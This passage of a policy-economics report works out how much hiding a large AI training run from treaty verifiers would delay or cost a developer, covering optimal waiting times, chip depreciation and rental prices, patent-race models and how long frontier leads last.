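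At g = 1.40, effective compute per dollar grows about fourfold each year, so losing half of a run's effective compute sets the evader back by 5.9 months of progress. An evader that would normally have trained for four months can recover some of this loss by starting earlier and training for longer. With s = 2, a hidden run of 8.6 months gets 63% of the effective compute of an open four-month run, compared with 50% for a hidden run of four months.

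Now suppose the project needs a particular capability and has no fixed date. The open run would take L₀ on today's chips with today's methods, so the hidden one takes s × L₀ if it starts at once. If the evader waits for a time w first, better chips and methods shorten the run, and the finishing time, counted from today, is

F = w + s × L₀ × e^(−gw)

Waiting a month costs a month, so it makes sense only if it shortens the run by more than that. At g = 1.40, a month's wait takes about 1.3 months off a twelve-month run but only 0.9 months off an eight-month one. The break-even length is again 1/g. When the slowed run is longer than that, the evader does best to wait until progress has brought it down to 1/g and then start. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives the wait, ln(g × s × L₀)/g, and the earliest possible finish:

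F = s × L₀, if s × L₀ is at most 1/g

F = (1 + ln(g × s × L₀))/g, if s × L₀ is longer

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues derived the formula in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999) for scientists planning long calculations. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on current machines would finish about three months sooner if the scientists waited a year before buying a computer.

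For the reference run, L₀ is four months and 1/g is 8.6 months, so waiting brings the finish forward only if s exceeds about 2.1. With s = 2, the evader should start at once and finish in 8 months. With s = 4, starting at once would take 16 months, but an evader who waits 5.3 months and then trains for 8.6 finishes in 13.9. With s = 10, waiting just over 13 months is best, and the evader finishes in 21.8 months instead of 40. Once the slowed run is longer than 8.6 months, each further doubling of s adds only ln 2/g, or 5.9 months, to the total time.

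If hiding also costs extra computation, s × m replaces s in the formula.

Most of the penalties researchers have measured are too small for waiting to help much. With the largest throughput loss that Gargiulo and Kulp reported, s = 3.26, the reference run finishes after 13.0 months if it starts at once and after 12.2 if the evader waits first. With Kimpson and colleagues' m = 1.93, waiting doesn't help. Waiting saves a lot of time only when hiding leaves the run a small share of the chips. At a share of 5.9%, s is about 17, and the reference run finishes after 26 months with waiting instead of 68 without it.

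This makes waiting more attractive relative to adding chips as the penalty grows. To finish a run with s = 10 in the original four months, the evader would need 200,000 chips, and each doubling of s would double that number. The hidden run also never has to last longer than 8.6 months, so a verifier who hopes to catch it in progress can't count on having 40 months.

One of the two assumptions that favour the evader is that it buys its chips when training starts. An evader who already owns a cluster and can't replace it gains only from better methods, so g falls to 1.10 and the optimum rises to 10.9 months. With s = 10, the run ends after 25.1 months.

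The other assumption is that the evader can use the better methods. A firm that employs experienced researchers and follows the field closely probably can. A small, isolated team may lag behind leading developers' methods, particularly the secret ones, and its effective g would then be lower.

The estimated rate of progress in methods hardly affects how long the reference run takes when the penalty is light, but matters a lot when it is heavy. With s = 2, the run takes 8.0 months if methods improve by a factor of 1.3 a year and 7.2 months if they improve by a factor of 10. With s = 10, it takes 34.7 months at the slower rate of improvement and 14.6 months at the faster rate.

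The length of ordinary runs also matters. If leading runs reach 8.6 months, as Epoch AI projects for around 2027, they will be at the limit before a developer tries to hide them. Doubling such a run would delay it by 5.9 months, not 8.6.

### When research or chip sales stop

A declaration rule such as the AI Act's does not restrict research or chip sales, so an evader can wait for others to make progress. An international agreement to slow AI development might restrict one or both. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains why compute limits alone may not last. As methods improve, dangerous models need less training compute, so governments have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually, developers could train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

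A halt also makes long hidden runs finish later, because it removes the benefit of waiting. The finishing times for the reference run, in months, are as follows.

| Slowdown | Nothing halted | Chip sales halted | Research halted | Both halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| s = 4 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 16 | 16 |
| s = 10 | 21.8 | 25.1 | 40 | 40 |
| s = 17 | 26.3 | 30.9 | 61.2 | 68 |
| Optimal run length | 8.6 | 10.9 | 40 | no limit |

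(Methods improve by 3 a year and chips by 1.35 a year unless halted.)

Stopping chip sales adds only 3.3 months to a run with s = 10, while stopping research adds more than 18, because better methods account for most of g. If research stops and only chips improve, the optimal run length is 40 months, so a run can be ten times as slow before starting later has any advantage. If both stop, g is zero, so no later run overtakes an earlier one and the full delay applies again, however large s is.

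With Epoch AI's newer figure for chips, 49% a year, a research halt has a slightly weaker effect. The optimum becomes 30 months, and a run with s = 10 ends after 38.7 months instead of 40.

Real agreements would probably fall somewhere between these columns. A cap on training compute might slow research without banning it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress in methods has historically depended on growing compute. They also note that AI companies use a large part of their chips for experiments, and a shortage of chips for experiments could also slow research.

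Progress could continue under a cap, though, because the contestants in Gundlach's data found their improvements with eight chips, too few for any verifier to notice. If research continued at the rate he measured for small models, a factor of 1.6 a year, and chip sales stopped, the optimum would be about 25 months. A run with s = 10 would then take 37 months, close to the full 40. If chip sales continued, the same run would take 30 months.

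A developer willing to break a rule on training may also break a rule on research. Its own discoveries would then keep its g above zero even while the rest of the field made no progress. Its g would depend on how many researchers it employs and how many chips it can spare for their experiments. Chips used for experiments can't be used for the hidden run at the same time.

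## Pricing the chips that a longer run ties up

With m = 1.93, the reference run needs 74,400 extra chip-months, which means running its 20,000 chips for 3.7 more months or using another 18,600 chips for four months. Their cost depends largely on what the owner would otherwise have done with the chips.

### What a chip costs per month

Chips lose value as they age. Accountants spread the loss over the years in which the owner expects to use the chip, and call the charge depreciation. Most companies use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every month:

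D = (P − R) / (12 × Y)

P is the purchase price, Y is the useful life in years and R is the resale value at the end of that life. A $40,000 chip with a five-year life and no resale value loses $667 in value a month. The price is realistic, since *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses the same figure for an H100 bought in 2023, including the chip's share of the server, network and storage.

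Power and upkeep cost

U = 730 × (w × e + c)

where 730 is the number of hours in a month, w is the chip's power draw in kilowatts, e is the price of a kilowatt-hour and c is the hourly cost of space and maintenance. Zeoli puts the total for an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which only $0.05 is electricity and the rest is rent for space in a data centre. He applies the same $0.40 to an H100, which probably understates its electricity bill a little. That comes to $292 a month.

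The income a chip could have earned elsewhere is

I = 730 × q × r

where r is the hourly rent and q is the share of hours for which a customer would have paid. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rent of $2.95 an hour for an H100 at the end of November. A chip rented out all month at that price earns $2,154.

Adding all three would count some costs twice. A chip ages and uses electricity whether it serves a customer or trains a hidden model, so an owner who would otherwise have rented it out loses only I. An owner who would otherwise have sold the chip, or never bought it, pays D + U. If the chip would have stood idle and unsold, the extra month costs only U.

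### How long a chip lasts

The accounting life, Y, is a company's estimate of how long it will use its equipment. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have lengthened theirs in recent years. Server lives of three or four years were once common, and five or six are now normal.

Amazon raised the useful life of its servers from five years to six in 2024, then cut it back to five for some equipment in 2025, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million, mostly for retiring equipment early. In the same month as Amazon's cut, Meta raised the useful life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years after an internal assessment. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, the previous figure was five years, and the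 change added $2.59 billion to Meta's 2025 net income. Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex*, from February 2026, uses six years for Alphabet's servers and gives a range of five to six years for the four largest spenders, including Microsoft.

The chips' physical life is longer. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Chip failure was not the reason in either case, according to Zeoli. On Delta, a US research cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year, though these rates are rough because they come from only six replaced cards. At 0.82% a year, the extra 74,400 chip-months would wear out about 51 chips, worth $2 million. Even ten times that rate would add only about $20 million.

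A chip's earning life ends when its rent no longer covers its running costs. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli finds that the same chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. That is still about three times what it costs to run. If rents kept falling at that rate, they would reach $0.40, roughly the chip's running cost, in another five to seven years, when the chip would be older than any that Zeoli lists.

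A chip earns most of its money early, though. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 and rented out 70% of the time earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third. He expects it to earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years.

### The dispute over depreciation

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming their chips last longer than they do. He called it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and put the understatement at about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Zeoli reports that rents on one-year H100 contracts had just hit a low of $1.70 an hour that October.

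Cooper isn't persuaded, because accounting rules define an asset's useful life as how long its owner expects to use it, so two companies can correctly give the same chip different lives. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price, which shrinks the difference in yearly charges. If a company's estimate is too long, it eventually has to take a visible loss, as Amazon did.

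Rising rents in 2026 have weakened Burry's case. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using its chips after fully writing them off. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, takes this as evidence that AI chips don't lose value as quickly as many investors assume. But Zuckerberg runs one of the largest fleets of these chips, so he has an interest in their value.

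Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, is more cautious about what can be inferred from old chips. A chip that works perfectly can still be economically obsolete if a new one does the same work for much less. High rents show that old chips are useful now, but what a buyer will pay for a chip depends on the rents it expects in future, which could fall if a shortage ends.

The dispute over depreciation periods matters much less for a hidden run than for shareholders. The extra 74,400 chip-months cost $41 million if the chips are depreciated over six years, $50 million over five and $83 million over three. Three years is a reasonable pessimistic figure, since Zeoli notes that lenders who accept chips as security want their money back in three to five years. The choice of period therefore changes the evader's costs by about $40 million, compared with the $800 million it spent on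 its original chips.

### Rents during the 2026 shortage

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | just under $2 | – | just under $5 | – |
| Early August | almost $3 | – | $5.50–5.80 | – |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

(Dollars per chip per hour. The H200 is an H100 with more memory; the B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.)

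The January and August prices come from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The September prices come from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, as reported in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November prices come from EconoTimes. Because the table mixes indexes, it shows the direction of prices better than the exact size of the rises.

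Even measures taken at almost the same time differ. Zeoli quotes an index that stood at $2.75 for the H100 a week after Ornn's $3.28. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 transaction price with providers' median advertised price of $3.53. S&P Global Energy, which has started publishing daily rental prices, says they vary by provider, service type and contract as well as by chip.

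The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tracked rents through the year using Ornn's data. By October, rents had risen by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111% and 54%. The Russian report's figures may instead measure how far rents stood above a six-year straight line, a gap that Asianet Newsable puts at 9% to 143% for the chips in the data.

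Rents didn't rise steadily. According to the Russian report, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering. 정 attributes the 22% one-month rise in H100 rents in late summer to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips.

Nvidia reported in November that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. It also said that cloud companies were using all the computing capacity it had supplied, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. As the seller, Nvidia benefits when demand looks strong, but the independent indexes also show rents well above their January level.

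### The bill for the reference run

| How the owner prices a chip-month | Per chip-month | 74,400 extra chip-months |
|---|---|---|
| Power and upkeep only | $292 | $22 million |
| Depreciation over five years | $667 | $50 million |
| Depreciation over three years | $1,111 | $83 million |
| H100 rent, chip rented out 70% of the time | $1,507 | $112 million |
| H100 rent, chip always rented out | $2,154 | $160 million |
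| H200 rent, chip always rented out | $5,022 | $374 million |

(Rents are those of 28 November 2026. The last row assumes that an H200 trains no faster than an H100.)

With straight-line depreciation, the cost is the same whether the evader trains for longer or uses more chips, because the number of chip-months is the same. Interest on the money tied up in the chips, at an assumed 10% a year, adds about $25 million in either case.

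An evader who buys 18,600 chips to widen the run must pay $744 million up front. After four months of use, the chips still have a book value of $694 million. Widening therefore costs $50 million in lost value if the evader can sell the chips for that much or put them to other work, and the full $744 million if it can't.

The age of the original cluster also matters if chips lose most of their value early. Zeoli prefers a front-loaded method of depreciation because it follows a chip's earnings more closely. Over a six-year life, that method charges about $11,400 for a chip's first year and $1,900 for its last. The extra chip-months would then cost $71 million on new chips but $12 million on chips in their sixth year. This would give an evader with an old cluster another reason to run longer instead of buying more chips.

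Chips usually lose value over time, but a shortage can make them gain value. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that one Blackwell workstation chip cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026. An owner who can sell at prices like these gains from holding chips, even if its accounts show them losing value.

### Diverted, rented and hidden chips

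A cloud company that takes chips from paying customers loses the rent those customers would have paid. At the November price, the extra chip-months cost it $160 million in H100 rent, more than three times the five-year depreciation. Writing the chips off doesn't reduce this loss, because customers pay the same rent for a chip whose book value is zero.

The loss is also the same whether the company takes 20,000 chips from customers for longer or 38,600 for four months. The two options lose different amounts of income only when the extra chips have customers and the original ones don't. For example, a company with a hidden cluster could run it for longer without losing any income, but would lose $160 million in rent if it borrowed 18,600 chips from its cloud business to finish on time.

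For such a company, even spending $744 million on new chips may be a sound investment. If it rents them out 70% of the time after the run, at today's price, they pay for themselves in about 2.6 years. The cost deters the company only if it can't raise the money, can't get the chips in time, or expects rental prices to collapse.

A developer who rents chips by the hour pays nothing up front, and pays the same extra $160 million whether it trains for longer or uses more chips at once. But a longer run exposes it to price changes. If rents rose by 22% after the fourth month, as H100 rents did in the month to early September, the remaining months would cost $35 million more.

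Fixed contracts favour a longer run over renting more chips. A developer who has rented 20,000 chips for a year pays for the full year whether training takes four months or 7.7, so the delay adds no cost unless the developer had other plans for the remaining months. Renting another 18,600 chips for a year would cost about $383 million at the $2.35 an hour that Zeoli gives for one-year contracts. Either way, the developer has to get past any identity checks on cloud customers.

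Some evaders can't buy chips at the normal price. IT之家, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a B300 system that sells for about $600,000 abroad sold for 18.5 million yuan in China, roughly 4.6 times as much. At the same markup, the 18,600 additional chips for the reference run would cost $3.4 billion. This markup is based on one reported price for one product, and an evader who needs thousands of chips might not find them at any price.

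The cost of delay and the cost of extra compute differ most for an evader whose chips are hidden. It can't sell the chips or rent them out without revealing that they exist, so their purchase price is a sunk cost. Running 20,000 such chips for another 3.7 months costs $22 million in power and upkeep, though a secret site may cost more to run than ordinary rented space. Finishing on time would cost the same $22 million plus $744 million for new chips, which the evader couldn't resell either.

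| Holder of the chips | Extra cost of a longer run | Extra cost of a wider run |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who can resell at book value | $71 million | $71 million |
| Cloud company diverting chips from customers | $160 million | $160 million |
| Developer renting by the hour | $160 million | $160 million |
| Developer renting on one-year contracts | close to zero | $383 million |
| Owner of hidden chips | $22 million | $766 million |

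(The first row is five-year depreciation plus power and upkeep. Interest is left out.)

The purchase price is a sunk cost only after the evader has paid it. An evader who is still planning can save money by buying fewer chips and accepting a longer run. With m = 1.93, buying 10,000 chips instead of 20,000 would save $400 million, and the run would take 15.4 months.

### Do hidden chips still age?

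Hidden chips become obsolete as quickly as any others. If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, the cost of replacing the 20,000 chips with equally capable new ones falls by about 9%, or $71 million, in 3.7 months. An owner who could have sold the chips at the start of those months loses that amount, in addition to paying for electricity and upkeep.

If an evader can't sell its chips, they lose the same value whether they are training or switched off, so the longer run doesn't cause the loss. A covert project also has no customers who might leave for a competitor with cheaper computing.

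Ageing does matter if the evader has another run waiting. If the chips are worth using for five years, they can complete fifteen four-month runs, but fewer than eight if each run takes 7.7 months. The $800 million cluster then costs $53 million per run in the first case and $103 million in the second. The difference is about $50 million, which matches the five-year depreciation charge for the extra months. Depreciation is therefore a fair price for those months when hidden chips are always in demand, but it is far too high for a developer who wants only one model.

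## Pricing a late finish against rivals

A 3.7-month delay costs the owner of hidden chips about $22 million, which is very little. The delay therefore deters an evader only if a late model is worth less, and that depends mostly on what other developers do in the meantime.

### A race for a single prize

Economists first studied this problem for inventions and patents. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, described firms competing for a reward that only the first to succeed receives. Spending more on research makes an early success more likely, but the exact date depends on luck. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a response with the same title, kept the race but changed how the firms pay for it.

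The model needs three rates, here per month. The firm's own success rate is h, its rivals' combined success rate is a, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a prize is worth for coming a month later. A firm that wins at time t must succeed at that moment (probability density h × e^(−ht)) before any rival has (probability e^(−at)), and the prize is then worth e^(−rt) of its value today. Adding up over all possible dates gives the expected share of the prize:

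∫ h × e^(−(h+a+r)t) dt = h/(h + a + r)

With h = 0.25, success takes four months on average, the same as the reference run. Let r be 0.01, so each month of waiting reduces the prize's value by 1%, and let each rival be as fast as the evader was before hiding. A twofold slowdown halves the evader's h.

| Equal rivals | Share at full speed | Share when slowed twofold | Part of the share lost | Loss on a $1 billion prize |
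|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% | 4% | $36 million |
| One | 49% | 32% | 34% | $166 million |
| Three | 25% | 14% | 43% | $106 million |
| Nine | 10% | 5% | 47% | $47 million |

With many rivals, the slowed firm loses close to half of its share. But its loss in money is greatest when it has only one rival, because a firm with many rivals would probably have lost the race anyway. An evader with one rival therefore has the most reason to pay for speed.

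How the evader pays for its chips matters too. In Loury's version firms pay for research up front, and each firm invests less as the number of competitors grows. Lee and Wilde added a running cost that stops as soon as someone wins, and found the opposite: more rivalry makes each firm invest more. If it spends x a month and pays a fixed cost F at the start, its expected profit from a prize V is

(V × h − x)/(h + a + r) − F

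Rivals reduce the firm's chance of winning, but they also shorten the time it must keep paying x. An evader that buys chips it can never resell is close to Loury's case, and one that rents by the hour is closer to Lee and Wilde's. More rivals would thus tend to make the first evader spend less on finishing sooner and the second spend more.

The formula fits a research project better than a training run. Doraszelski (2003) points out that in models like these, what a firm has learned from past research does not affect its current effort. The chance of success in these models is the same every month, however long the firm has been trying. A training run is much more predictable, since after three months of a four-month run the developer is three-quarters done.

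Suppose instead that the evader's run takes exactly four months and only the rival's date is random. The evader's share is then e^(−(a+r)T), where T is the length of the run. If a slowdown doubles T, the share against one equal rival falls from 35% to 12%, a much larger loss than before. Each month of delay removes 23% of the remaining share, compared with 1% when there is no rival.

If both finish dates are predictable, the effect of a delay depends on how far ahead the evader is. An evader with a five-month lead still finishes first after a 3.7-month delay and loses none of the prize, while one that was level with its rival loses all of it.

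Being visibly behind may also stop a developer from starting. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* considers two firms whose chance of a discovery rises with the time they have already spent on research. If both firms would lose money by racing to the end, any head start, however small, is enough to keep the follower out. Rivals don't know about a hidden run, so it can't discourage them in this way, but a rival's public lead can still discourage the evader.

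### What second place is worth

Few markets give everything to the winner. Suppose a follower still gets a fraction φ of the prize when it finishes. The expected share becomes

h/(h + a + r) + φ × a/(h + a + r) × h/(h + r)

The second term is the chance that the rival wins first, followed by the discounted wait until the evader finishes too. Against one equal rival, a twofold slowdown then has these effects:

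| Follower's part of the prize (φ) | Share at full speed | Share when slowed twofold | Part of the share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 32% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 48% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 81% | 7% |
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 4% |

If second place is worth half as much as first, the deterrent effect falls by more than half. If second place is worth as much as first (φ = 1), the evader loses only what it would lose if it had no rival.

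Coming second can also take less computation. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its release in August 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reached 149.7 with V4-Pro in April 2026, eight and a half months later. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 operations and V4-Pro's at 9.7 × 10^24, about a seventh as much. It labels the first estimate speculative, and one pair of models can't establish that followers generally need less compute. Still, a developer that only wants to match an existing model may save far more computation by waiting than hiding would require.

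### How long leads last

Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest lead in that period, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. At the median pace, a model that finishes 3.7 months late misses two changes at the top.

But many of those changes were a developer replacing its own model. The release dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models allow a count by developer instead:

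| Leading developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |

The median here is 78 days, or eleven weeks, and the three long OpenAI leads cover more than 70% of the whole period. This count is more useful than the seven-week figure for a firm deciding whether to accept a delay, because a firm loses nothing when its own next model takes first place from its current one.

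Even this count is inexact, because Epoch AI treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, including one well within the margin of error, and recalculates old scores as new data come in. In one edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 161.3 to 161.0. In the later list, Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7, and OpenAI's last lead ends after 180 days only because of this change.

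The newest leader is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on a separate index. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, lists its score as 174. GPT-4 scores 122 on that chart but 126 on the earlier list, so the scale has changed and the size of the increase since June is unclear.

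Since late 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year. A 3.7-month delay therefore amounts to about 4.3 points, slightly less than the difference in score between OpenAI's best models of October and December 2025.

Imitators take longer to catch up with the leaders than the leaders take to pass each other. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning on furniture assembly. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

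These lags limit the value of a hidden run even for a developer with no competitors. Suppose a developer secretly training a model wants the cyber capabilities that the best closed models have today. If nothing slows its four-month run, it gets them two or three months before it could download a similar model. If hiding stretches the run to 7.7 months, a similar model is free to download before the run ends, and the developer gains nothing by training its own.

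That argument has gaps. The average lag between open models and the frontier doesn't guarantee that an open model will have the one skill a project needs, and a state may want to train on secret data that no public developer has. The best open developers might also stop releasing their models, by choice or because an agreement requires it. But while releases continue, an evader who wants a model close to the general frontier has to compete with open models.

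### The break-even price of a month

With m = 1.93, an evader can avoid the 3.7-month delay by adding 18,600 chips, provided it orders them early enough. Dividing the cost of those chips by the months saved gives the value a month must have before the purchase pays:

v = (extra cost of the wider run)/(months saved)

The last column below compares each result with $600 million, an estimate of what one month of growth is worth to a leading developer.

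| What happens to the extra chips | Cost | Break-even per month | As a share of $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evader resells them at book value | $50 million | $13 million | 2% |
| The evader rents them on one-year contracts | $383 million | $103 million | 17% |
| They are worthless after the run | $744 million | $200 million | 33% |
| Worthless, and bought at 4.6 times the normal price | $3.4 billion | $920 million | 153% |

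The $13 million figure holds only if the original chips would have had no other use during the delay. If they would have, the longer run costs about as much as the shorter run on more chips, and finishing months earlier adds almost no cost.

The $600 million is based on Anthropic's reported revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. Average monthly revenue therefore rose from $3.85 billion to $5.65 billion over three months, or by $600 million a month. A company one month behind that growth takes in $600 million less each month until it catches up. If it catches up after one month, it loses $600 million in total.

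On those numbers, a firm of Anthropic's size that can resell the extra chips should buy them even if only a fiftieth of its growth depends on finishing on time. If the chips are worthless afterwards, a third of its growth has to depend on finishing on time to justify the purchase. A firm a tenth as large, with monthly growth of $60 million, would still be justified in buying the chips if it could resell them, but not if they would be worthless afterwards.

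The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. One reason is that revenue isn't profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. According to Financial Express, the loss was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The operating result worsened by $1.5 billion even though revenue grew by $5.4 billion, so it would be rash to count each extra dollar of sales as a gain.

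Growth is also slowing. Monthly revenue rose by about $760 million a month between the first and second quarters, but by $600 million a month between the second and third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) leaves open whether demand will keep growing exponentially or is nearing saturation. In a saturated market, firms would have to take customers from each other, so being late might matter more despite lower total growth.

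Fixed spending commitments make a late finish more expensive. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. A company that owes such sums whether or not its next model is ready can't cut its spending much if the model is late, so more of the lost revenue comes out of its profit.

The biggest doubt is whether being first on an index brings in the revenue at all. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, when OpenAI held the top of Epoch AI's index for all but three weeks. It grew by less in the third quarter, after Fable 5 took the lead. Customers may care about particular uses, such as programming, where the ranking can differ. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year before. None of this suggests that Anthropic would have lost most of its growth by spending a few weeks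 in second place.

A month is probably worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to a leading firm. That is clearly more than $13 million and clearly less than $920 million, but the $200 million for chips that become worthless falls within the range. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a commercial developer with a cloud business from paying for extra compute to avoid the delay, though it might stop a developer that has to hide the extra chips for ever.

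### Delays that developers have accepted

Several AI developers have supported a slowdown, which is surprising if a month is worth so much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

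Support for a general slowdown is weak evidence of what falling a month behind would cost a firm, because a delay that everyone shares costs each firm very little. If the evader and its one rival both slow to half speed, the racing formula gives each of them 48% of the prize instead of 49%. A firm can sincerely want a shared slowdown and still pay a great deal to avoid being the only one that is late.

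Anthropic's own pace had meanwhile increased. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

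The same report contains a better example of a developer accepting a delay. Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026 and still had not released it when METR reported on 5 November. Even if that model became Fable 5.2, customers waited more than three months for it, nearly as long as hiding would delay the reference run.

Anthropic could still use the model during those months, however. Its staff used unreleased models for their own research, and those with access to the most capable one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR took this figure from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity. A late release gives up sales but leaves the developer with the model, whereas a slowed training run postpones both the sales and the use of the model. The three months therefore show that a leading firm can tolerate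 a gap between training and sale, but not how much it would lose by finishing the training late.

### If an agreement stops the rivals too

This analysis assumes that the evader is racing against rivals. A working agreement on AI would remove much of the competition that makes delay harmful to the evader, which is a problem for a verifier who relies on delay. With one equal rival, a twofold slowdown cuts the evader's share from 49% to 32%, a loss of 34% of what it hoped to gain. Once the agreement has stopped that rival, the same slowdown cuts the share only from 96% to 93%, a loss of 4%.

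A rival also changes how much the evader would pay to avoid the delay. With m = 1.93, an evader facing one equal rival is justified in spending $744 million on chips that become worthless if the prize is worth more than about $4.7 billion. With no rival, the prize has to exceed $22 billion. If the run's length is predictable, the two thresholds are $3.4 billion and $21 billion. Most evaders without a rival would take longer instead of buying the chips, and a very patient state, with a discount rate near zero, would lose almost nothing by doing so.

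The first of two replies is that an evader knows it is breaking the agreement itself and may suspect that others are too. Let q be the probability it assigns to there being an equally fast hidden rival. The arithmetic is the same as for a follower who keeps a fraction 1 − q of the prize, so the earlier table applies. With a twofold slowdown, the evader loses 14% of its expected share if q is 0.5 and 7% if q is 0.2.

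Those percentages assume that the other evader runs at full speed, but verification would probably slow it too. If hiding halves the speed of both runs, buying extra compute to recover the lost speed would raise an evader's share from 48% to 65%, which is still a strong incentive for anyone who is sure the other run exists.

Fear that others are evading the agreement restores some of delay's deterrent effect, but that effect shrinks as states come to trust the agreement. A state that believes the verifier would catch everyone else has little reason to hurry. Delay therefore deters best when confidence in the agreement is low, which a verifier would not want.

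The other reply is that an early lead may compound, because a developer can use its new model to build the next one sooner. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and expects fully autonomous contributions to grow. If a model makes research 1.9 times as fast, a developer who gets it 3.7 months late does 3.7 months of work at the old pace during the delay, instead of 7.0. It therefore falls another 3.3 months of work behind.

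That loss is fixed if the speed-up stays at 1.9. If research speed keeps doubling every year, a developer who follows the same path 3.7 months later stays 3.7 months behind, but the capability gap also doubles every year. An evader who expects this has a reason to hurry even without a known rival, because each month of early work would extend its lead over the states that keep the agreement.

It is hard to judge from the evidence so far how much weight this deserves. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he also defends the redactions, partly because the details could help others go faster.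 Anthropic evidently thinks its relative speed is worth protecting.

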